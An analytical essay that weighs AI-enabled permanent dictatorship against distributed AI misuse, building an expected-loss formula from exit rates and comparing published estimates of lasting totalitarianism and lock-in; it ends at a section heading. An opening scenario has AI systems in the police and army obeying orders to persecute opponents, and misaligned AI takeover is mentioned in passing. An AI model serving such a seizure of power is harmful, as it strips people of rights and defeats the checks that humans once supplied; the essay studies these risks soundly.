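# Weighing probability against permanence in concentrated and distributed AI failures

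## The two kinds of failure and how permanence enters the sum

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could bring disaster in two ways that call for opposite remedies. In a concentrated (or unipolar) failure, one person, group or state uses AI to gain lasting control that nobody else can check. In a distributed (or multipolar) failure, the disaster comes from many independent actors who each hold powerful AI. Restricting the strongest systems to a few trusted actors makes mass harm by scattered actors less likely but gives those few more power, while spreading the systems widely does the reverse.

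Anyone choosing between these policies has to compare the dangers. A common starting point is that the concentrated failure is less likely but permanent, while the distributed failure is more likely but recoverable. That may be roughly right, but it is too vague to settle the choice, because "permanent" and "recoverable" cover a very wide range of durations and because it leaves out how bad each year would be.

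### Two scenarios

Boaz Barak, who works at Harvard and OpenAI, describes both dangers in *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), an essay on how the next decade or so could go very badly. He places possible remedies on an axis from control to distribution and warns that a measure against one danger can make another worse.

Barak's account of concentrated power suggests a scenario in which an elected leader installs AI systems throughout the tax authority, the police and the army, then orders them to go after political opponents. The AI systems carry out the order, whereas human officials might have leaked it, reported it or resigned. Courts and legislators, who in Barak's view have adapted to AI much more slowly than the executive, react too late, and the leader stops holding elections that matter. In earlier centuries, the ruler's death would at least have reopened the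 question of who would rule. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, the philosopher William MacAskill argues that technology could remove that limit by letting rulers live indefinitely or pass their values intact to AI successors.

In a hypothetical distributed failure, a small group with a grievance and some laboratory equipment downloads a freely available AI model and uses it to get the expertise the group lacked. (Barak thinks lack of information holds back biological attackers more than nuclear or chemical ones, since the biological materials may already be within many people's reach.) The group releases a pathogen, and millions die before vaccines arrive. The survivors rebuild over some decades, while other groups have the same model.

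That second story is a case of distributed misuse, meaning deliberate mass harm by small groups or individuals with wide access to AI. Most available estimates of distributed failure concern misuse, though the category is wider. Barak guesses that a bad outcome would most likely be a "hot mess", his term for a pile-up of job losses, distrust, smaller attacks and international tension with no single cause. That seems hard to quantify, so the comparison is mainly between people using AI to seize power and people using it to cause mass harm. Takeover by a misaligned AI system, one that pursues goals its makers did not intend, is a different danger that matters here only where an author compares it with a human coup or human misuse.

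A forum post, *Distinguishing ways AI can be “concentrated”*, separates the development of AI, the hosting of AI services, and control over what the systems do. Concentrated failure concerns control, which could remain spread out even if a few companies built and hosted nearly all the leading models, as long as millions of users directed them. The post's author thought control was still fairly diffuse, but a commenter replied that whoever owns the models and hardware can cut everyone else off. The author answered that hosts depend on paying customers and may have to honour contracts. That is a fair description of ordinary business, but it is less reassuring about a coup, because someone about to take over a state has little reason to care about losing customers.

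### Badness per year and duration

*The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework* (MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder, 2022) splits the value of a state of affairs into its significance, which is its average value per unit of time, and its persistence, which is how long it lasts. Multiplying the two gives the total value. (The third factor, contingency, is the extent to which that value depends on a particular decision, and it matters when assessing what an intervention achieves.) For a danger that may never arrive, the total must also be multiplied by the danger's probability.

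A very persistent outcome can have high or low significance. A ruler who lasts ten thousand years might be a sadist or a tolerable administrator. The Forethought essay gives reasons for pessimism, chiefly that people who seize power are more likely than average to have sadistic or psychopathic traits. It also points out that a ruler able to design his subjects could make them prefer the regime, and so would not need to surveil them. How bad each year of that would be depends on what one thinks is wrong with it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) likewise allows that humanity could permanently lose influence over its future while staying alive and materially prosperous.

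For distributed failures, the same paper helps define recovery. By its definitions, a catastrophe is not existential if humans survive, enough civilisational capacity persists or can return, and people keep or can regain meaningful agency. Recovery need not restore today's institutions or technologies. This standard is fairly generous, and the choice of standard affects the calculation. Someone who requires a society to regain its former wealth will assign the same pandemic a longer duration than someone who requires only that it can govern and feed itself.

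### The formula

Putting the pieces together gives

**Expected loss = p × s / (m + d)**

where

- **p** is the probability that the failure happens within a stated period;
- **s** is the loss in each year that the bad state lasts, compared with how things would otherwise have gone, in any unit so long as both failures use the same one;
- **m** is the exit rate, the yearly chance that the bad state ends because the regime falls or society recovers;
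- **d** is the yearly chance that everything ends for other reasons, such as an unrelated extinction.

The fraction 1 / (m + d) is the average duration. If something has the same chance h of stopping each year, it lasts 1/h years on average, just as it takes six throws of a die on average to get a six. With an exit rate of 1% a year and no other hazard, a regime would last a hundred years on average, though some would fall in the first decade and others would survive for three centuries.

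The calculation includes d because expected loss measures the difference between a world with the failure and a world without it. If an asteroid would have killed everybody in the year 9000 either way, the dictatorship stops making a difference that year. Tarsney (2023), in *The epistemic challenge to longtermism*, built models on this idea to test whether anyone can usefully influence the far future. Thornley, in *Summary: The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, explains that a difference someone makes today continues to count until an "exogenous nullifying event" removes it, either by ending the better state in the world that had it or by bringing it about in the world that lacked it. Tarsney gives these events a single constant yearly probability. His worked case is preventing extinction, but he says the model also fits efforts to improve political institutions.

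Separating m from d is useful because different things affect them. An economic model in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) includes both. In each year of a dangerous period, civilisation may pass out of the period, and an event may destroy it. Solving the model's equation for a constant yearly value, with m and d in place of its own symbols, gives a denominator of m + d − md. The last term corrects for years in which both events would occur, and it makes almost no difference at rates this small.

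The thresholds that Thornley reports show how much the answer depends on the yearly rate of nullifying events. Tarsney asked whether $1 million spent on preventing an existential catastrophe does more good than the same sum spent on public health in poor countries. In a model where humanity eventually settles other star systems, prevention does more good if the yearly rate is below about 0.000135. In a model where humanity stays on Earth, the rate must be below about 0.000000012, roughly ten thousand times lower. More generous assumptions about what prevention achieves and how valuable a future civilisation would be raise the Earth-bound threshold to about 0.006. Nobody knows the true rate with anywhere near the accuracy this comparison needs.

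### An invented example

Every number in this example is invented. Let s be 1 for both failures, so a year under the dictatorship is as bad as a year in the aftermath of the catastrophe. Let d be 0.0001, or one chance in ten thousand per year.

If the concentrated failure has a probability of 1% and an exit rate of 0.0001, its average duration is 1 / 0.0002, or 5,000 years, and its score is 0.01 × 5,000 = 50. If the distributed failure has a probability of 20% and an exit rate of 0.02, it lasts about 50 years on average and scores about 10. The concentrated failure's score is about five times as high, even though it is one-twentieth as likely.

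If we raise the dictatorship's exit rate to 0.01, so that it has a 1% chance of falling each year, its average duration drops to 99 years and its score to about 1. The distributed failure, still at 10, is now ten times worse, although the probability of each event is unchanged.

| Invented case | p | m | Average duration | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrated, durable | 1% | 0.0001 | 5,000 years | 50 |
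| Concentrated, fragile | 1% | 0.01 | 99 years | 1 |
| Distributed, always recovers | 20% | 0.02 | 50 years | 10 |
| Distributed, 2% never recover | 20% | 0.02, or 0 without recovery | 249 years | 50 |

The bottom row drops the assumption that civilisation always recovers. Call the fraction of catastrophes from which it never does the non-recovery share, r. In those cases the exit rate is zero, only d ends the loss, and the average duration is 1 / 0.0001, or 10,000 years. The score becomes

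0.2 × [(1 − r) / 0.0201 + r / 0.0001]

and it reaches 50, level with the durable dictatorship, when r is about 2%. At that point the two catastrophes in a hundred that never end contribute 40 of the 50 points, and the other ninety-eight contribute 10. At an r of 5% the distributed failure scores about 109. So a small non-recovery share can outweigh everything else in the sum, and a debate about whether pandemics are "recoverable" is mostly a debate about whether r is 0.1% or 3%. The word itself is no help with that.

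Equal badness is doing some work in these figures. If a year of dictatorship were only a fifth as bad as a year of the aftermath, the durable regime would score 10 and tie with a catastrophe that always ends in recovery. The choice of d matters as well. In a world with a 1% chance of ending every year for unrelated reasons, permanence is worth little, because hardly anything lasts: the durable dictatorship falls to about 1 and the always-recovered catastrophe to about 7. Discounting later years by 1% a year has practically the same effect, since a discount rate simply adds to the denominator. People who disagree about whether permanence should dominate may therefore agree about dictators and pandemics and disagree about how much the year 5000 counts. (Some authors reject expected value as the rule in the first place, and would put avoiding permanent disaster, or keeping options open, ahead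 of the sum.)

### Exit rates that are uncertain or falling

Real exit rates are uncertain, and the expected loss depends on the average of the durations they imply. Suppose the dictatorship's exit rate is equally likely to be 0.0001 or 0.01. The corresponding durations are 5,000 years and 99 years, which average about 2,550 years and give a score of about 25. The more obvious method, averaging the two rates, gives about 0.005, a duration of 194 years and a score of 2, which wrongly places the dictatorship well below the always-recovered catastrophe's 10. With these invented numbers, a probability of only 18% that the regime is the durable kind is enough for the dictatorship to tie with the catastrophe.

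Tarsney notes in a footnote that when the rate m is unknown, each year that passes without the event is evidence that the rate is low, so the effective rate falls over time. The non-recovery share has such a large effect for the same reason, since it represents a small probability that m is zero. Showing that most AI dictatorships would be fragile therefore does not make the concentrated failure unimportant, because the argument must also address the small chance of no recovery. The same applies to arguments that dismiss the distributed failure because most catastrophes would be survivable.

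An exit rate could also fall because a regime works to lower it. The Forethought essay calls this "lock-in escape velocity". A government that is secure for ten years uses that time to secure itself for another twenty, then uses those twenty to secure another forty, and so on. Suppose, for illustration, that it has a 10% chance of falling in each stage. During the first decade, its exit rate is about 1% a year, which would give an average life of under a century if it stayed constant. But because the stages double in length, the regime has a 35% chance of lasting more than ten thousand years, the length of ten stages (setting d aside). An observer in the first decade could not distinguish this regime from one with a constant exit rate by counting how often such governments fall.

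The formula also holds s constant, which could understate how much permanence matters. If civilisation would otherwise have spread through space, the value lost to a bad regime grows every year. Tarsney notes that when the yearly rate of nullifying events is high, value in his space-settlement model comes mostly from Earth, and cutting the rate tenfold raises the value about tenfold. Once the rate is low enough for settlement to matter, value over much of the range varies with the inverse fourth power of the rate, so a tenfold cut raises the value about ten-thousandfold. Whether to include possible space settlement in the sum is therefore an important choice, because including it will outweigh most differences in probability.

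### Converting between horizons

The remaining trouble is with p. A probability means little without a period attached, and published estimates of lasting totalitarianism and engineered pandemics do not share one. If the yearly risk is constant, the risk over a longer period is

**1 − (1 − yearly risk)^years**

The part in brackets is the chance of getting through one year safely, and raising it to the power of the number of years gives the chance of getting through all of them. A yearly risk of 0.1% gives a risk of about 9.5% over a century. A yearly risk of 1% gives about 63%, less than the 100% you would get by adding the yearly risks, because some centuries would contain several such events and others none.

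Raising the chance of surviving a whole period to the power of one over the number of years, then subtracting the result from one, gives the equivalent yearly risk. Tarsney does this for the astronomer Martin Rees's estimate that humanity has a 50% chance of not surviving the next century. The equivalent yearly risk is about 0.69%.

Comparing raw figures without this step can reverse a ranking. In another invented example, a dictatorship has a 5% chance of arising within 75 years, and a catastrophic attack has a 3% chance of occurring within five. The dictatorship looks more likely, but its risk per year is about 0.07%, while the attack's is about 0.6%, nearly nine times as high. At that rate, the probability of an attack over 75 years would be about 37%.

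The 37% figure is based on a constant yearly risk, which may be wrong for either failure. A seizure of power might be possible mainly during a short window in which one group has far better AI than everyone else. Extending a five-year estimate of that risk over a century would then exaggerate it. The yearly risk of misuse could instead rise, since the number of people able to attempt it may grow. *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017) gives a simple model of how long a civilisation survives when some number of actors could destroy it. If the median survival is 600 years with a constant number of actors, growth of 1% a year in that number cuts the median to about 190 years and raises the risk over two centuries from about 21% to about 52%. The model ends at the first use of a civilisation-ending technology, which is equivalent to a non-recovery share of 100%, so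 its results don't apply to attacks that people survive.

Survivable attacks, unlike a permanent dictatorship, can happen more than once. At a constant 1% a year, the chance of at least one attack in a century is 63%, but the expected number is one. If each attack does new damage, it is better to multiply the loss per attack by the expected number than by the chance of at least one.

Authors sometimes have to compare figures defined over different time horizons, and they should then say what the comparison leaves out. Tarsney, for example, checks a figure defined over a thousand years against an estimate of extinction risk from biotechnology in the next hundred. He notes that this ignores that lowering the risk this century might also lower it in later ones, and that a civilisation that survives this century might still die out in the following nine.

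## Two estimates of lasting world totalitarianism

Two published estimates of the chance of lasting world totalitarianism differ by more than a factor of ten, but they cover very different periods, so comparing them requires converting between time horizons. In 2008 the economist Bryan Caplan put the chance at 5% over the next thousand years. In 2024 Stephen Clare, writing for 80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on careers tackling large global problems, estimated the chance over about a hundred years, beginning with a far lower figure and later raising it to about 0.3%.

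Both estimates are for totalitarianism, which is narrower than dictatorship. Caplan uses the term for a regime that tries to remake the people it rules, which requires an official ideology, police terror, and control of the army, the press and the economy. He excludes ordinary authoritarian government, which he thinks has lasted well through history and may still be the most common kind. A ruler who used AI to stay in power forever but left people's beliefs and private lives alone would arguably fall outside both estimates, though his rule would still be a concentrated failure.

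### Caplan's 5%

In his chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), Caplan notes that the main totalitarian regimes did not last. Hitler's lasted less than thirteen years, and the Soviet and Chinese regimes softened after Stalin and Mao died. Caplan leans towards seeing this as an accident rather than inherent to totalitarianism, but admits that there is little evidence, since the collapse of the Soviet bloc was so interconnected that it amounts to one data point. Only military defeat removed the Nazis, and Stalin and Mao were at their most secure while millions starved. The weak point was succession, because later leaders were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth.

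He attributes much of that to the existence of freer countries. Senior officials could see that people there were richer and happier, and they lost faith in their own system. A regime could cut itself off, as Communist Albania did, but then it would stop learning from other countries and eventually fall too far behind to defend itself. A totalitarian government of the whole world would not face this dilemma, because its officials would have no other country to compare it with and no rival could threaten it if it stagnated.

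This is why Caplan worries more about world government than about surveillance. He doubts that better surveillance alone would make such regimes last longer, since they could already keep their populations in fear. Closet sceptics inside the party were the danger to them. Technology that found those sceptics, stopped them being born, or kept the leader alive would do more to prolong their rule.

His headline figure is a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge during the next thousand years and last for a thousand years or more. He adds four conditional figures:

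- 3% if genetic screening for personality becomes cheap and accurate and parents remain free to use it as they choose;
- 10% if the same technology comes with extensive government regulation;
- 0.1% if the number of independent countries does not fall during the thousand years;
- 25% if the number falls to one.

The first of these is below 5%, so Caplan thinks lasting totalitarianism would be less likely if screening were cheap and in private hands. Parents want different things for their children, so their choices would produce a varied population, whereas a government might use the same tests to breed out dissent.

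Caplan's two figures about countries differ by a factor of 250. If the number of countries either holds up or falls to one, with nothing in between, his overall risk of 5% implies about a 20% chance of a single world state. The implied chance is lower still if in-between cases carry more than 0.1% risk, as they presumably do. This is hard to reconcile with his remark, elsewhere in the chapter, that world government seems likely to emerge gradually over a few centuries. If "likely" means better than even, the overall figure should be at least 12.5%. Perhaps he had in mind loose unions whose members would still count as separate countries. He calls the whole exercise guesswork, and someone who trusts his conditional figures more than his overall one could reasonably go higher than 5%.

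These figures matter when considering central control as a remedy for other dangers. Terrorism, epidemics and environmental damage are standard arguments for stronger world institutions, and Caplan fears that exaggerated alarm about them will lead people to build a world state that later becomes totalitarian. In a 2008 post on the economics site Econlib, he called totalitarianism the greater threat.

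Taken at face value, these estimates imply that merging all countries into one adds about 25 percentage points to the risk of lasting totalitarianism, compared with keeping today's number. If the disasters a world state prevents would be just as bad and last just as long, it breaks even by cutting their probability by 25 points over the same thousand years. Someone who thinks scattered actors have a 50% chance of permanently destroying civilisation, and that only a world government could stop them, should accept the added risk. The case for a world state is much weaker if people would recover from the disasters it prevents. A 25% chance of a thousand-year regime is an expected 250 years of it. If a pandemic's aftermath lasts fifty years, and each of those years is as bad as a year under the regime, the world state would have to prevent five otherwise certain pandemics to offset those 250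 years.

Caplan accepts that a small probability of totalitarianism is the lesser evil if humanity really is doomed without decisive action. But he thinks people claim to be in that position far more often than they are.

The 25% averages over all the ways the world might come to have one government, including careless ones, so it does not measure the effect of a particular design. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who co-edited the volume, suggested to Caplan that a democratic world government might protect people from a totalitarian one better than the present arrangement does. Caplan replied that any world government will begin democratically, and that the danger is what it may become once no free country is left outside it. That is a good reason not to treat democratic origins as a safeguard, but it doesn't show that every constitution would have a 25% chance of failing. Neither 0.1% nor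 25% applies to most proposals to police dangerous technology, because they fall far short of merging all countries.

A world state that became totalitarian might not provide the safety that people created it for. Subordinates in totalitarian systems are afraid to pass on bad news, and Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade. But Caplan acknowledges that such regimes can be very effective against a danger they take seriously, as when Stalin built nuclear weapons very quickly.

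### Clare's three steps

In 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, Clare breaks the problem into three steps and multiplies them:

**25% × 25% × 5% ≈ 0.3%**

The initial 25% is the chance that future technologies, particularly AI, make it technically possible to entrench a regime. Past regimes fell to foreign enemies, resistance at home or a botched succession, and Clare thinks AI might counter all of these threats. He also notes that new technology can help resisters share information, which is one reason his estimate isn't higher.

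Clare next estimates a 25% chance that a leader or group tries to use the technology in this way, based mostly on historical evidence. V-Dem, a research institute that studies democracy, classifies about half the world's countries as autocracies, and the world is slightly less democratic than it was twenty years ago. Totalitarian movements have often wanted to expand, and in the mid-1980s about a third of humanity lived under communist regimes. Some rulers have also tried to stay in power permanently. Nursultan Nazarbayev, who ruled Kazakhstan for nearly three decades, spent millions in state money on life extension.

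On that evidence, 25% seems low. Half the world's governments would be autocratic, so it would be surprising if a tool that could keep a government in power forever became available and nobody tried to use it three times out of four. Raising this factor to 90% brings the total to about 1.1%. But the extra attempts would include many feeble ones, so the chance of success given an attempt should be somewhat lower.

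The last factor, 5%, is the chance that whoever tries gains a decisive advantage over rivals and then entrenches their rule. Clare keeps it small because an aspiring permanent dictator would have to solve hard technical problems, overcome fierce resistance, and head off unforeseeable social and technical changes. No past regime came close to doing this. Other countries would also have strong reasons to intervene, and he suggests that some of the nearly $1.2 trillion that NATO members spent on their armed forces in 2023 could count as effort against this danger. The 5% therefore depends partly on people fighting back, and the chance would be higher if they took the low figure as a reason to relax.

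Clare calls the calculation rough and invites readers to put in their own numbers. Doubling each factor gives 50% × 50% × 10%, or 2.5%, which is eight times his answer, and halving each gives about 0.04%. On a subject like this, people could easily differ from him by a factor of two at each step, so their estimates could fall anywhere in that range.

### The two figures on one scale

At a constant rate, Caplan's 5% over a thousand years is about 0.5% per century, compared with Clare's 0.3%. Over the full thousand years, Clare's rate comes to about 3%. The original figures differ by a factor of about sixteen, but over the same period the estimates differ by less than a factor of two, which amounts to agreement given how much guesswork both involve.

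The constant rate fits neither estimate well. Caplan says world government hardly seems a realistic threat today, so he presumably puts the risk below 0.5% for the coming century and higher for later ones. The danger Clare describes may be confined to a short window of AI advantage, in which case repeating his figure ten times overstates the total.

Caplan and Clare also estimate the probability of different events. Caplan requires a government of the whole world that lasts at least a thousand years. Clare requires a regime that dominates all or a substantial part of the world and entrenches itself indefinitely, which is looser about territory but stricter about time. A world government that fell after 1,100 years would count towards Caplan's 5% but might not count towards Clare's 0.3%.

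This difference has caused some confusion. In an earlier profile of the same title for 80,000 Hours, Benjamin Hilton (2022) treated Caplan's 5% as the risk of perpetual totalitarianism, then judged the true risk to be much lower on the grounds that most long-lasting regimes would not be perpetual. Caplan had only claimed a thousand years, so part of the disagreement was about wording.

That version of the profile also quoted a more useful test from the philosopher Toby Ord. A dystopia that eventually ends is still an existential catastrophe if humanity has by then lost almost all its chances of a worthy future. If those chances survive, it was a dark age. By this test, some of the regimes in Caplan's 5% would be dark ages, and a shorter regime might be an existential catastrophe.

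The estimates differ most in the route they expect to world totalitarianism. Caplan expects world government to come through gradual, peaceful union, as in the European Union. In a footnote, he considers Bostrom's suggestion that one country could use a breakthrough in AI or nanotechnology to subjugate the others, but finds it highly implausible because modern communications would not let the first mover keep its monopoly for long enough. This judgement is old, since he was posting highlights of the chapter on Econlib (2005) three years before the book came out. Clare's calculation centres on that kind of decisive advantage.

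So the two estimates are similar partly by coincidence, since the two men were worried about largely different things. Someone who accepted both arguments should come closer to adding the figures than to averaging them, which would give up to about 0.8% per century. The combined risk would be a little lower than the sum because the routes overlap, as Clare also lists the possibility that international institutions drift towards totalitarianism.

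### The earlier figure of 1 in 30,000

Clare's first published calculation came out about a hundred times lower. Readers who quoted it at the time preserved the steps:

| Step | First version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | 10% that an AI system gives its controller a decisive edge | 25% that entrenchment becomes technically possible |
| Attempt | 3% that a totalitarian state invents it first, or that the first state to do so becomes totalitarian | 25% that a leader or group tries |
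| Success | 1% that the state entrenches its rule perpetually | 5% that they gain a decisive advantage and entrench |
| Result | 0.003%, roughly 1 in 30,000 | 0.3%, roughly 1 in 320 |

80,000 Hours told readers that it had updated the article in response to feedback, and the higher figure was in place by September 2025. The verbal summary barely changed, from Clare's "much less than 1%" in the newsletter *Why Orwell would hate AI* (2024) to "below 1%" in the revised profile. Both descriptions fit both numbers, which is a fair argument for Caplan's habit of asking people for a figure.

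Every factor rose, and the middle one rose most, about eightfold. The first version required a totalitarian state to win the race or the winning state to become totalitarian, while the revised version requires only that somebody try. This includes a head of government or a company that starts out under democratic law, which one reader of the first version had asked about.

### Whether multiplying steps biases the answer

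People often distrust this kind of calculation because every extra step multiplies the answer by something less than one, so an author can reach a tiny number just by listing enough steps. The multiplication itself introduces no bias, as long as the author judges each step on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened:

**P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)**

Forgetting that assumption can make the estimate much too low. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two kinds of future are equally likely. In one, AI proves very powerful, and the three steps have chances of 50%, 50% and 10%. In the other, it doesn't, and all three chances are zero. The average chances are 25%, 25% and 5%, the same as Clare's inputs, and they multiply to 0.3%. But the real risk is half of 2.5%, or 1.25%, which is four times as high. The error comes from estimating the chance that someone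 would try to use the technology with an average that includes futures where it never arrived.

Clare does not seem to have made this mistake. He says his 5% is conditional on entrenchment being possible and someone attempting it, and his middle step is about using technology that must already exist. A reader who substitutes new numbers could still make the mistake.

Estimates may also be too low because people are reluctant to call a step nearly certain and write 90% where they should write 95%. Over ten steps, that lowers the combined probability from 60% to 35%. Over three steps, the drop is only from 86% to 73%, and none of Clare's factors is close to certain. People also tend to find a detailed story more believable than a bare claim, which pushes estimates up, even though each added detail makes the story less likely.

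Clare's own revision is the best evidence against blaming the method. Both versions have three steps, but their answers differ a hundredfold, so the difference comes from the inputs. The complaint is stronger when it concerns routes that a chain leaves out, because a chain describes only one way for an outcome to happen and the total risk has to include the others.

Very small estimates are also suspect because the reasoning behind them may be wrong. The blog Slate Star Codex describes experiments in which people answered trivia questions and stated their confidence. Those who gave themselves a 1 in 100,000 chance of being wrong were wrong about 15% of the time. Trivia is a loose guide to forecasting, and this result doesn't mean that every 1 in 100,000 event happens 15% of the time. But if there is even a 2% chance that the reasoning behind the 1 in 30,000 estimate is badly off and that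 the true risk is 5%, this possibility alone contributes 0.1%, about thirty times the original estimate. Adding the same 0.1% to the revised estimate of 0.3% would raise it by only a third.

### Losing one country

David Althaus, who has written with Tobias Baumann about the long-term risks from malevolent people in power, was among those who thought the first figure too low. He objected mainly to the choice of event being estimated. He agreed that a totalitarian regime is very unlikely to control all or most of humanity's future, but thought it considerably more likely, perhaps more than 1%, that such a regime, or one with some other fanatical ideology, would control a sizeable part of it indefinitely.

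Althaus also doubted that the rest of the world would reliably resist. Autocracies often cooperate, as Germany, Italy and Japan did in the 1940s and as Russia, China, Iran and North Korea to some extent do now. He estimated that autocracies make up roughly 20% to 25% of the world economy and suggested, as a naive extrapolation, that a coalition of them might end up with a similar share of the future if they did not reform. Another commenter replied that an alliance without a common ideology is opportunistic and would probably break up if the United States withdrew from its global role. Althaus thought shared hatred of Western democratic principles might hold it together. His conclusion doesn't depend on the alliance lasting, though, as long as the autocracies are so hard to conquer that nobody removes them.

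Clare's profile describes a version of this called "one country is lost", in which a totalitarian government in one large country uses surveillance, AI and other tools to control its population indefinitely. It doesn't have to invent the technology, because it can buy, copy or steal it later. Clare also says that entrenchment in one powerful country may be the most likely way for totalitarianism to shape the long-term future. Yet his 0.3% estimate leaves this path out, because the estimate's final step requires a decisive advantage over rivals, which a government doesn't need to lock in its rule at home.

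As an illustration, if the first two steps stay as they are and the chance of success at home alone is 20%, the path has a probability of 1.25%, about four times Clare's headline estimate of 0.3%. If the country held a fifth of humanity's future, the expected loss would equal a 0.25% chance of losing everything. Including the path would then nearly double the estimate.

Caplan's argument about neighbours, by contrast, implies that a regime sharing the planet with freer and richer countries should have a higher exit rate than a world government. Such a regime either lets its officials see those countries or falls behind them, and Caplan argues that one of these eventually ends it. Whether this still holds depends on whether AI can supply loyal officials and new technology without foreign contact, and on how easily a country with advanced weapons can defend itself. If both factors favour the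 regime, free neighbours would do very little for the people living under it.

### The later profile on extreme power concentration

When Clare's profile came out, 80,000 Hours classed stable totalitarianism as an "emerging challenge" and recommended work on it only to some people. In April 2025 the organisation published a short page, *AI-enabled power grabs*, on how AI developers, military leaders or politicians might use AI to take control. Rose Hadshar wrote the full profile, *Extreme power concentration* (2025), and updated it that December. The profile carries the organisation's highest rating, and Hadshar calls the problem one of the most pressing in the world.

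By July 2026 the menu on the organisation's website listed extreme power concentration second among its "core problems", after power-seeking AI systems and just ahead of engineered pandemics. "Catastrophic AI misuse" appeared in a separate list of emerging priorities, and stable totalitarianism was in neither list. The menu is only a rough guide to how the organisation ranks these problems, but concentrated power has clearly gone from a marginal concern to a central one.

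The change does not mean that it now thinks a thousand-year totalitarian state is likely, because Hadshar's subject is a wider event, in which a small number of people come to make all the important decisions about the future. They need no official ideology or police terror, and they might even be benevolent. Both profiles describe badly neglected problems, so neglect can't explain the promotion. Likelihood explains it better. Clare's profile gave low probability as the only reason for doubting that stable totalitarianism was one of the most important problems, whereas Hadshar thinks some of the forces behind power concentration, such as AI replacing human workers, are "decently likely".

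She reports that top AI researchers see a 50% chance that AI will be able to automate all human tasks by 2047. Clare's 25% chance that entrenchment becomes technically possible within a century looks cautious by comparison, though an AI that could do every job might still be unable to keep a government in power for a millennium.

A more broadly defined event is also less permanent on average. Hadshar expects extreme concentration of power to be hard to reverse, but she notes that there could be a long path from seizing one institution, even a powerful government, to controlling everything that matters. If power concentration were ten times as likely as Clare's stable totalitarianism but only a tenth of the cases became permanent, the expected loss from permanent cases would be unchanged. The higher rating therefore cannot simply be used as a higher p in the sum.

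Hadshar also considers the trade-off that worried Caplan, but from the opposite side. In 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, she accepts that catastrophic misuse of bioweapons and similar technologies would be much less likely if only one actor had the dangerous capabilities. But she argues that regulation, international coordination and better safety techniques are other ways to manage misuse, and that a struggle for sole control could make everyone more reckless. Some measures, such as audits that check whether anyone has tampered with an AI system's goals, reduce the danger from both concentrated power and misaligned AI. She thinks it is unclear whether concentration would raise or lower the other risks from AI overall.

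Even measures meant to prevent concentration of power can shift the risk from one group to another. Hadshar gives the example of government oversight of AI companies, which might make it harder for a company's leaders to seize power but easier for officials to do so.

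## The AGI and Lock-in report: could AI make a regime permanent?

No totalitarian regime has yet lasted a century. The Nazis ruled Germany for twelve years, and the Khmer Rouge ruled Cambodia for four, murdering about a quarter of the population. The Soviet regime lasted 74 years, from 1917 to 1991, although 80,000 Hours gives the figure as 79. The Kim family had ruled North Korea for 76 years when Clare wrote his profile.

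Clare blames rivals abroad, resistance at home and succession for the fall of such regimes. War ended Mussolini's Italy, imperial Japan and the Khmer Rouge as well as Nazi Germany, and the Soviet Union fell apart a few years after Mikhail Gorbachev came to power. Each of the three forces contributes to the exit rate m, and at low rates the contributions roughly add up:

**m = rate from rivals + rate from resistance + rate from succession**

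If each of the three rates is 1% a year, the regime lasts 33 years on average. A drug that stopped the leader ageing would at best remove the succession risk and raise the average to 50 years. To be permanent, a regime would have to bring all three rates close to zero.

### The historical exit rate

*Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2014) catalogued the 280 autocratic regimes that existed between 1946 and 2010 in countries of more than a million people. It defines a regime by the rules, written or not, that determine which group leaders come from. Egypt's regime therefore continued when Hosni Mubarak replaced the assassinated Anwar Sadat, because the same group stayed in charge. When clerics replaced the Shah of Iran in 1979, a new autocratic regime began.

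Leaders lasted about seven years on average before being ousted. Regimes lasted about fourteen, which implies that roughly 7% ended each year. Monarchies fell at about 2% a year and military regimes at about 13%. Inkstick's *Revolutions and Lasting Change Part II*, an article about research by four political scientists, similarly reports that ordinary authoritarian governments lasted about 15 years and those founded through revolution nearly 40, or exit rates of about 7% and 2.5% a year.

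Harm can continue after a regime ends. More than half of the regime breakdowns that Geddes and colleagues recorded led to another autocracy, so countries left autocracy altogether at a rate of only about 3% a year. If the next dictator is as bad as the last, the calculation should use that lower rate.

At any of these rates, a regime would be very unlikely to last a thousand years. At the monarchies' 2%, the chance is about 1 in 600 million. For an even chance, the exit rate would have to be about 0.07%, roughly a thirtieth of the monarchies' rate. Caplan's 5% is therefore plausible only if world government or new technology would push the rate far below any in the historical record. We can't rule that out from the record, which includes neither a world government nor an AI police force.

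### What the report claims

In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue that AI could lower the rate that far. They assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every relevant task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. With AGI, they claim, a large majority of the world's economic and military powers could set up an institution that pursued almost any chosen goal for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. They argue that this is feasible, but say little about whether anyone would do it. The goal could also be good, such as protecting democratic voting.

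Finnveden and his co-authors define lock-in by predictability: a feature of the long-term future becomes locked in when wide uncertainty about it gives way to a much smaller set of likely outcomes. The term usually means a state that has almost no chance of changing once it arrives. Their definition covers a ruler who could change course any day but predictably won't. They acknowledge that it has the drawback of treating a rash decision and the settled view of a society that has reflected for centuries as the same kind of event.

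### Keeping the goal intact

People can disagree about how a written constitution applies to cases its drafters never imagined. Finnveden and colleagues propose storing a mind that can judge new cases, either an emulation of a human brain in software or an AGI built to interpret the rules. Whenever a hard question came up, the institution would start a fresh copy and ask it. MacAskill, in his Forethought essay, compares this to conjuring up Madison and Hamilton to interpret the American constitution in place of the Supreme Court.

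Digital error correction would keep the stored mind from decaying. It adds redundant information to a file so that a computer can detect and repair a few wrong bits, and it fails only when many errors occur at once. Such failures usually have a local cause, such as an earthquake or a dropped machine, so the institution would keep copies in many places and replace any it lost.

Suppose the institution has ten storage sites, each with a 1% chance of being destroyed in a given year. If the risks are independent and the institution rebuilds lost sites at the end of each year, the chance of losing all ten in the same year is 0.01 to the tenth power, or 1 in 100 billion billion. But a world war or a determined saboteur could hit all ten together, so good storage protects the goal much better against accidents than against enemies.

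### Loyal officials

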